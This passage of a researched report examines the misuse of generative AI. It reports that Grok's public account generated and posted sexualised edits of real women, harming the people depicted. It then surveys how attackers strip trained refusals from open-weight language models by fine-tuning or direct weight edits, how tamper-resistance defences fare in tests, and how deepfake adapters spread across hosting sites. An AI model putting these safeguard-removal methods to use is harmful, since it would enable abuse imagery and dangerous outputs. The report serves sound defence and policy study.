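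However, an operator can fix only the faults it recognises. Conger and colleagues report that after the January changes, Grok's public account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in other close-fitting clothes. X later told the Canadian office that violations had fallen by about half, but didn't give the starting number. xAI could not provide figures for the app and website.

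By June, xAI had improved its detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing, and it had begun testing a system that considers the context of a request. That month, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes were still on the platform. This doesn't by itself show that the new filters failed, because old images can remain online after the company fixes the model that made them.

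One company's judgement determines how safe a hosted model is for everybody, so central control can also spread a mistake quickly. The "Edit Image" button reached X's users within about two days, and xAI hadn't properly tested what they might do with it.

### One group, two services

xAI and X have belonged to the same corporate group since March 2025. This could have made prevention easier. The group could see the original photograph, the request, the result, the account that asked and the thread where the picture appeared. It could even have hashed each abusive image as Grok produced it and blocked re-uploads from the first copy, without the delay that normally weakens hash matching.

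Instead, generation and publication became a single step. Someone who makes a fake with a separate app has to decide to post it, and the platform has a chance to check it. Grok posted its own output automatically. Bouchaud found that when people summoned Grok in a reply, the post they were replying to was somebody else's 97.5% of the time, so the woman in a photograph could find the altered version directly beneath it. (That percentage covers every kind of request to Grok, including ordinary questions.)

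X also did a poor job of removing the images. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's URL could open it.

The risk assessments by X and xAI left a gap. X had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model but didn't add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the public account, arguing that the account was just another way to reach existing features. The Canadian office disagreed, because the account made every result public. Vergnolle adds that none of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of CSAM as "low risk".

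Commercial incentives may also have mattered. In early January, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. A platform has less reason to restrict a popular feature of its own than to block harmful pictures from another company's generator. Outsiders can provide a check only if they can see the data. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

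### What regulators have done

Malaysia had restricted Grok nationwide by 12 January, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Ofcom opened an investigation into X the same day. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, but it had not yet issued a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

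The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the outcome as undecided.

In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's images without valid consent. The companies had argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, but the commissioner's office replied that the companies had built, hosted and offered the tool. It recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused but agreed to annual independent audits. The commissioner can't fine them or force them to comply, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog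 says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

The EU has since banned AI systems that generate CSAM or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban, which is part of the AI Act, applies from 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). It covers both apps built for this purpose and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

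Regulators will have to decide what counts as reasonable and which pictures the ban covers. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, altering existing material doesn't count as manipulation if it leaves intimate parts no more exposed and any sexual activity unchanged. Many of the Grok pictures showed people in swimwear, not naked. Reuters also avoided requesting full nudity, which might have fallen under the US Take It Down Act. An operator can decline to undress strangers even if the result would be legal, so it doesn't have to wait for these legal boundaries to become clear.

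## What happens to trained refusals when weights are open

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the filters that surround a hosted version, and the developer cannot see or decline their requests. The only safeguards that come with the download are those the developer trained into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them.

The developer also can't recall the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights have "no undo button", because people can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a corrected version helps only if people choose to install it. (They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models.) If Grok's image model had been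 open, the people making abusive pictures would have had no reason to install the changes xAI made in January 2026.

Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override the models' safeguards. But these companies can still monitor those customers and close their accounts.

### Why a little more training undoes a refusal

Refusal training leaves in place most of what a model learned in pretraining, when it was trained to predict the next word. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" on top of abilities the model already has. An attacker who removes the wrapper can use those abilities without having to teach them to the model.

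In the earlier example, preference training multiplied the odds of a refusal by 403. Further training that divides those odds by 403 returns them to their original value.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals with very few examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 64 harmful examples. The altered model scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). A version with 8 billion parameters scored 0.83 after the same kind of attack, so the larger model was no harder to alter.

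People can also weaken refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents changes the weights too, and nothing in that training rewards the model for refusing. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss such damage.

Removing refusals doesn't require training. Much of a model's tendency to refuse depends on a few recognisable patterns in its internal activity, and people can edit the weights directly to suppress them. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that this takes minutes on consumer hardware and needs no specially prepared data.

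### Two ways to make tampering harder

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates an attack during training. In each round, the software fine-tunes the model on harmful examples for several steps and measures how strongly the altered model still prefers to refuse. (In one step, the software looks at a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly.) It then changes the original weights so that the model would refuse more reliably after such an attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give the objective, which in simplified notation is

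L(θ) = E[L_TR(a(θ))] + λ L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the weights the developer will release, a is a simulated attack drawn at random from a chosen set, and a(θ) stands for the weights after that attack. E is the average over attacks. L_TR is small if the attacked model is more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. L_retain is small if the released model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity stays close to the original model's. λ sets how much L_retain counts. Training searches for the θ that minimizes the total.

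Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) measures how a model behaves during training after someone has tampered with its weights, whereas ordinary refusal training measures its behavior with the weights intact. TAR's weakness is that the developer has to choose the set of attacks in advance.

SEAM, by contrast, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful answers, g_h, with the gradient for ordinary tasks, g_b, using their cosine similarity:

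sim(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (|g_h| |g_b|)

SEAM trains the model to minimize the cosine similarity between its gradients for harmful and ordinary answers. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If it is close to −1, a small training step that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. An attacker who keeps training should end up with a model that complies but is no longer useful. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and to be worse at producing harmful answers.

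### How these defences did in tests

Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT harmfulness score above 0.74.

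Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But it also reduced the model's general-knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before anyone had tampered with the model, a loss few developers would accept for so small a gain. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

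The defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and data with 2% harmful material. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this situation, it cut the score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company whose training data contains some harmful text by mistake. Against a full-strength attack, none of the tuned defences brought the score below 0.82.

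Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning the defended models. Their main attack edited the models directly to remove refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after the edit, on three public test sets.

| Test set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
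| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM hardly helped because its trap depends on the attacker following a gradient, which this edit doesn't do. TAR did better on two of the test sets, but on HarmBench it made the model answer more harmful requests even before the edit. The 33% figure is also doubtful, since the paper elsewhere reports 77% for what it describes as the same test, and 20 randomly chosen versions of the edit were enough to reach 66%.

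These figures somewhat overstate how easy the attack is, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a success if any of them worked. But an attacker can test versions beforehand. With only the ten versions that had worked best on other requests, the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time against SEAM on all three test sets, and 15% to 61% of the time against TAR. Kuo and colleagues then added simulated edits to the training, which reduced the attacks' success rates by only 10% to 20%.

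A longer attack can also defeat a defence that withstands a short one. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences and tested six, not including TAR and SEAM, on four models. They fine-tuned each defended model on three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, though the smallest rise was only 0.022. With Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

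One defence, VAA, withstood attack on one model, Zephyr, where the score never exceeded 0.069. But VAA had already reduced that model's accuracy on general tests from 66% to 43%. On another model, the attack on VAA raised harmfulness but cut accuracy from 46% to 26%, roughly what guessing would give, which would leave the model of little use to an attacker.

According to Zloczower and colleagues, the general pattern arises because the developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then see the weights and decide how long to train. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes simulating larger attacks during training. This may make tampering harder, but the attacker can still choose a longer attack than the developer simulated.

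Independent testing of defences matters a great deal. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

### Decoy answers

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that people will succeed in removing a model's refusals and tries to make the altered model unreliable. The released model refuses harmful requests as usual, but if someone removes its refusals, it gives fluent answers that are often wrong in some critical detail. The training simulates this removal and rewards wrong answers from the altered model. Separate parts of the training keep the unaltered model close to its original behaviour.

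Russinovich tested a defense on eight models with requests about chemical and biological hazards, and it met the criteria for success on seven. After an attack removed those seven models' refusals, an AI judge rated 51% to 90% of their answers as containing a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. For the eighth model, the share was 20%.

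An attacker can recover some correct answers by making the same request many times and comparing the results. With 64 answers per request, this produced a fully usable procedure for two of 24 requests with Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 with Qwen3.5-27B. The defence therefore worked much better on Qwen3-14B, although both rates are uncertain because so few requests were tested.

Decoys can't protect a model whose original version is already public, because an attacker can use that version. They also don't help if someone tricks the unaltered model into answering, since it still has its correct knowledge. A wrong answer may itself be dangerous, for example if a failed chemical procedure injures the neighbours. Russinovich accepts that safe use would need closer supervision of what the decoys contain.

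The method also suits only misuse that depends on correct output, such as following a recipe, which a wrong quantity may make worthless. Fraudulent emails and propaganda can do harm without being correct.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data with text related to biological threats removed. Their filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, or 8% to 9% of all documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and discarded about 5% at that stage.

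The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge of biological threats with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful material.

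The table compares the resources that attackers used in these tests.

| Attack | Data | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit to remove refusals (Russinovich) | None specially prepared | Minutes on consumer hardware | Refusals removed |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model (Hossain and colleagues) | 64 harmful examples | Not stated | StrongREJECT score of 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning defended models (Zloczower and colleagues) | 9,000 harmful examples | 3,375 steps | More harmful in all 72 runs |
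| Restoring filtered knowledge (O'Brien and colleagues) | 24,453 documents | 17 hours on two H200 processors | Filtered models still resisted |

Even the 34 processor-hours in the last row cost only about $100 if renting an H200 costs $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money, but they expect good data to be the real obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This is a guess, since they say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data affects the result.

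A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the questions. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can find the passage could also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is less convincing if the passage is hard to understand and the model can explain it.

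Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or willingness to comply from almost any text. If so, filtering could prevent a model from learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it would do little to prevent fraud, because a model can learn most of what it needs to write a convincing scam from ordinary business letters.

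### Does filtering really make a model harder to alter?

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the Deep Ignorance result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Using two of the same models, they argue that the models' apparent tamper resistance depends on how their weights happen to be scaled.

A tiny model with two weights, a and b, and output a × b × x shows how this is possible. Its output should equal x, but it starts with a = 0 and b = 1, so it always produces 0. If x is 1, one training step of size 1 changes a to 1, and the model is exactly right. Multiplying the original a by ten and dividing b by ten gives a = 0 and b = 0.1, and the output is still always 0. But the same training step now changes a only to 0.1, so the output becomes 0.01. The two models behaved identically before training, but the first learned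 much faster.

Large language models contain many pairs of weights that people can rescale in the same way without changing the model's answers. Rosati and colleagues rescaled these pairs in the filtered and unfiltered models, which took one pass over the weights and required no data. They then fine-tuned each version on 1,172 multiple-choice questions for 293 steps and tested it on 100 new ones, repeating each experiment three times.

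| Model | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn fast | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling alone made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. It also let the filtered model learn the training questions about as fast as the ordinary unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues support this with a proof that removing information from a model can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. They construct a model that contains no information about the answers and still learns them in one step.

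The proof shows that leaving something out of a model's training data isn't enough for a developer to promise that the model will resist tampering. The experiment also shows that a short fine-tuning test can mislead testers unless they try different scalings.

Rosati and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle how much resistance filtering provides in practice. They write at one point that the earlier results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but elsewhere they limit their conclusion to their own runs and amount of training. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim. They trained for 293 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues trained for about 10,000 on a different kind of material. Rosati and colleagues also rescaled the filtered model to learn faster but didn't try this with the unfiltered one, although an attacker would use the fastest version of each. On the new questions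 the filtered model was still six points behind, but with only 100 questions the gap could be due to chance.

Another problem is that the two studies used different questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they removed questions that models could guess. Rosati and colleagues drew on a larger pool of 1,273 questions, so some of the improvement they measured may reflect better guessing rather than more biological knowledge. A better test would repeat the long attack on both models at several scalings, using questions that are hard to guess. Until then, filtering remains the most promising of these defences for dangerous facts, but its advantage is less certain than it looked in 2025.

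### Who a removable safeguard stops

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into four groups. Ordinary users run it as they find it, perhaps with ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine. Professional teams can modify it more extensively, and a few organisations have resources comparable to the original developer's. A refusal that takes some skill to remove should stop most ordinary users.

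People who lack the skill to remove a model's refusals can use a copy that somebody else has altered and published. If a million people download a model, one in 10,000 of them can remove its refusals, and one in 20 of those shares the result, then 100 people have the skill and everyone else can download five altered copies. According to Russinovich, altered copies appear within days of the release of essentially every popular model.

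More expensive tampering also has to succeed only once. If restoring filtered knowledge costs $50,000, that may deter an individual, but one group could pay it and publish the result for everyone. A defence therefore has to deter everyone who is able and willing to do this.

Refusals may still stop people who act on impulse and don't look for an altered copy. They also protect people who use an app built on an open model, if the app's developer keeps the refusals. Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up after a refusal and how many search for another model.

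Size is a further barrier for the largest models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But such a group could run an altered copy on its own servers and sell access to it. Its customers would again depend on an operator who can see their requests, but this operator would have removed the safeguards on purpose.

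Because altered copies spread so easily, Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model before release by what a capable attacker could make it do. They also suggest releasing models in stages. Z.AI did this with its model GLM-5.3, giving it first to selected security partners, then offering it as a hosted service, and publishing the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives others time to prepare and lets the developer stop if testers find something alarming, but only until the weights are public.

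## Open image and video models and the sites that host them

Most image and video generators can't refuse a request in words, so the developers of open ones rely on three other safeguards. They can choose the training data, add a separate filter that checks finished images, or edit the trained weights so that the model no longer generates certain kinds of images.

The filter is the easiest of these safeguards to remove. When the British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022, it included a filter that blocked sexual images. But the filter was a separate program, so anyone who ran the model on their own computer could switch it off. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released four months earlier and kept on its own servers. OpenAI filtered the model's training data, prompts and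 outputs. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it at scale to make sexual fakes of particular individuals.

### Filtering the training data

LAION-5B, the image set used to train Stable Diffusion 1.x, appeared in March 2022. Stanford researcher David Thiel reported CSAM in it in December 2023, and LAION released a corrected version in August 2024.

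LAION-5B also contained a lot of adult pornography. Stability AI filtered this out before training Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Reddit users complained that the new version was poor at generating sexual images, celebrities and artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each version on Civitai, a site where people share image and video models. The last column of the table is calculated from their ratios.

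| Version | Released | Sexual images in training data | Variants tagged as sexual | Other variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August to October 2022 | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | From November 2022 | Filtered | 186 | About 900 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

Version 2.x had 99.5% fewer sexual variants than 1.x, but it also had about 99% fewer variants of every other kind, because hardly anyone adopted it. The sexual share of variants fell from about 33% for 1.x to 17% for 2.x. At that share, 2.x would have had about 19,000 sexual variants if it had been as popular as 1.x. Filtering probably caused some of 2.x's unpopularity, but Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes to the model's design and the community's preferences may have contributed.

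People who wanted sexual images also had no need to modify version 2.x to produce them, because they could keep using 1.x. The comparison therefore shows the effect of filtering one model while an unfiltered one remains available. It doesn't show how much misuse would remain if every developer filtered their models.

Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images with SDXL, although the company doesn't say so in its technical report. They infer this from how people used the model, so SDXL can't count as separate evidence that training data drives misuse. The episode still suggests why a developer might hesitate to filter again.

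A controlled experiment gives more discouraging evidence on whether filtering stops people who are willing to alter the model. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on two collections of pictures. They trained one version on each full collection and another after removing the pictures that software recognised as showing children, since a model that can't draw children can't draw CSAM. Testing for CSAM itself would have been illegal, so they prompted the models for a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses.

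If a share r of attempts succeeds, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, a success rate of about 23%. The filtering software had missed some of the children, and the models had learned from those pictures. The children they generated did look about seven years older than those from unfiltered models. But 16 minutes of fine-tuning removed most of the protection, and the models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

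Fine-tuning can undo even a perfect filter on training data. To simulate such a filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it was not in the model's training data. None of their prompts produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 out of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gives open-weight models "no protection".

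That conclusion is too strong if applied to everyone who downloads a model, because some people won't fine-tune it or look for a copy that someone else has altered. Creţu and colleagues also acknowledge that the stand-in may be easier to generate than abuse imagery. But the conclusion is hard to dispute when applied to a determined offender. Filtering can also make a model less useful to honest users. One of the filtered models became worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of the playground pictures had children in them and were filtered out.

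### Erasing a concept from the weights

Retraining a generator is expensive, so a developer may prefer to edit a finished one, a technique called concept erasure. At each step, an image generator predicts which part of a noisy picture is noise. Let e(c) be the original model's prediction when the prompt asks for an unwanted concept c, and e(∅) its prediction when the prompt is empty. The difference between them points towards the concept. One common method trains the model to respond to c with

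e(∅) − λ[e(c) − e(∅)]

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect. A request for the concept then steers the picture away from it.

Erasing a concept from an image model changes how the model responds to a request more than what it can draw. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) concludes that current methods mainly disrupt the link between text and image and don't fully remove the concept.

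Fine-tuning can undo erasure even by accident. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each model on four photographs of a dog, as an owner might to generate pictures of a pet. The table gives the share of prompts that produced nudity before and after this fine-tuning, for five of the methods. "Adversarial" prompts are optimised by software to get round the erasure.

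| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 52% → 83% | 94% → 95% |
| UCE | 28% → 54% | 86% → 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% → 30% | 12% → 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% → 14% | 38% → 38% |
| SHACE | 2% → 6% | 14% → 26% |

These figures overstate how much nudity returned, because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. The before-and-after comparison is still informative, because Li and colleagues used the same test both times.

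Their own method, SHACE, relies on their finding that fine-tuning leaves some of a model's attention heads, components that help link the words of a prompt to parts of the picture, almost unchanged. In an erased model, these heads tend to drift back towards their original behaviour during later training. SHACE does not alter these heads and makes its changes elsewhere, so later training undoes less of the erasure.

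Li and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor any similar method is guaranteed to hold up if someone deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of such training. But as with language models, anyone with the weights can train for longer than the developer tested.

### Which video models people misuse

Kamachee and colleagues argue that video is repeating the history of still images. In their view, developers contribute to harm they could have foreseen and reduced when they train a capable model without effective filtering, add no later safeguards and publish the weights.

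To find out which models people use, they chose ten families of open video generators, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models. They searched for each name on Civitai, on a site that archives Civitai's models, and on six Reddit forums, three of them devoted to sexual content. They then divided each model's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means the model appears disproportionately in sexual material. They also looked for safeguards in the developers' reports and wrote to all ten developers, but only CogVideoX's developer replied.

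| Model | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio for variants on Civitai and the archive | Ratio for videos on Civitai | Safeguards the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence on filtering training data |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No figure | Licence forbids NCII |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | Licence forbids NCII |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None |
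| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Unspecified filtering and testing |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | No figure | Testing for sexual content, licence forbids NCII |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No figure | None |

A few models dominate. Stable Video Diffusion and Wan, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, together accounted for 86% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums. Wan made up 62% of the sexual variants on Civitai and the archive, and 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai.

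Kamachee and colleagues also describe HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately sexual, but each has a ratio above 1 on only one of the three measures. Wan's 94% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wan also generated 91% of Civitai's other videos, which suggests that people there use it for all kinds of video.

All these figures concern sexual content in general, which Kamachee and colleagues use as a stand-in for fakes of real people. A later study, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), supports this choice. It covers 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people, posted on one board of the forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. A commercial detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and about 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family. These attributions are guesses, so the exact shares are uncertain, but Wan's lead is large.

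The evidence for a pattern is therefore good, but the evidence that developers' choices caused it is much weaker. Alibaba reported filtering sexual content from all of Wan's training data, yet Wan still had the highest ratio. Mochi 1 had one of the lowest, although its developer reported no safeguards. Alibaba may have filtered badly, and Mochi 1's developer may have taken precautions without reporting them. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that developers disclose too little for them to analyse directly how safeguards affect misuse.

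Wan may simply have been better than its rivals, easier to run at home, or supported by more adapters. A fairer test would compare two releases of the same model that differed only in their training data. Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x come closest, but they also differed in other ways.

The study provides even less evidence about the effect of publishing weights, because all ten models had open weights. For comparison, Kamachee and colleagues looked at xAI's Grok Imagine, a hosted model that allowed sexual videos. When they included Grok in the calculation, its ratio on Reddit was 0.58 and Wan's was 1.39. They collected these data in November 2025, about a month before people began using Grok to digitally undress strangers on a huge scale.

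The stronger argument for their position is that a developer can make misuse take more work by filtering its training data and testing a fine-tuned copy before release, but loses that chance once the weights are public. None of the ten developers reported testing for sexual content after fine-tuning, although many people use altered copies.

### Hosting sites as a control on tools

Most people who want an adapter download one that somebody else made. A site that refuses to list an adapter is therefore applying a distribution control to the tool rather than to the pictures it produces. This could be efficient, because one adapter can produce any number of pictures.

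*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some of the targets were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 33,804 adapters made to depict identifiable people, 15% of the models and adapters it studied. Both counts rely on labels that Civitai's users attach to their uploads, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

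At the time, Civitai banned explicit images of real people but allowed adapters that reproduced their faces. It could enforce the ban on its own pages but not on what people made with downloaded adapters. Users could also offer a reward, called a bounty, to anyone who made the adapter they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) describes a notice that Civitai displays on some bounties for real people's likenesses. The notice permits only work-safe images and lets the person depicted ask for the bounty's removal, which they can do only if they find out about it.

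In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people. The news site 404 Media called the ban a major blow to non-consensual AI pornography. Payment companies can pressure commercial sites because those sites need to take money from their users, but they have much less influence over sites that charge nothing.

Many of the models remained available. Kamachee and colleagues describe an organised effort to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face, whose rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

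In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) followed this movement across eight hosting sites. By the end of May 2026, they had found 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised a use that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. About 41% had copies or listings on more than one site. About 12% (roughly 2,900) remained available through an archive after the original site had banned them. Models moved to that archive in large numbers on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier set of rules.

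The total of 23,947 counts versions and copies separately, and it includes lawful adult pornography and models that infringe copyright. Only 935 of the models advertised a real person's likeness, compared with the 35,000 found a year earlier. Civitai's ban may well have removed a great many, but Wang and colleagues also searched with 99 general keywords, which could easily miss an adapter named only after the person it depicts. Nobody seems to have repeated the earlier count with the same method since the ban.

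Sites could make removals last longer by sharing information about the models they remove, such as cryptographic hashes. A copied model file is often identical to the original, so another site could recognise it by its hash unless somebody had altered it. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share intelligence, though this wouldn't help with an archive that publishes no content policy. They also found two companies that run 3,930 of the models on their own servers for paying customers or app developers. Those companies could refuse to offer the models, and could also check the requests and the results.

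Even an incomplete ban may deter some people. Kamachee and colleagues cite research that found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, while a fake nude of a classmate has no legal version. But many people who make such fakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and they are the most likely to give up if the tool is hard to find.

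Bans on likeness adapters probably protect celebrities best. Cui and colleagues found that the adapted models shared on the 4chan board overwhelmingly depicted famous women, but 56% of the sexual images and videos showed people who weren't famous, compared with about 5% in earlier studies. A video model can animate a single photograph, so someone targeting an acquaintance may not need an adapter of her face. To make such targeting harder, a hosting site would have to remove adapters for sexual content more generally, including those that consenting adults use lawfully.

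None of these measures affect the 202 custom models that IWF analysts saw on one dark-web forum in December 2025. The forum's owners want the files there, and no payment company can put pressure on them. Investigators can sometimes recover captions or the names of training images from a model file, which may help them trace its origin, but makers can remove this information.

### Laws against the tools

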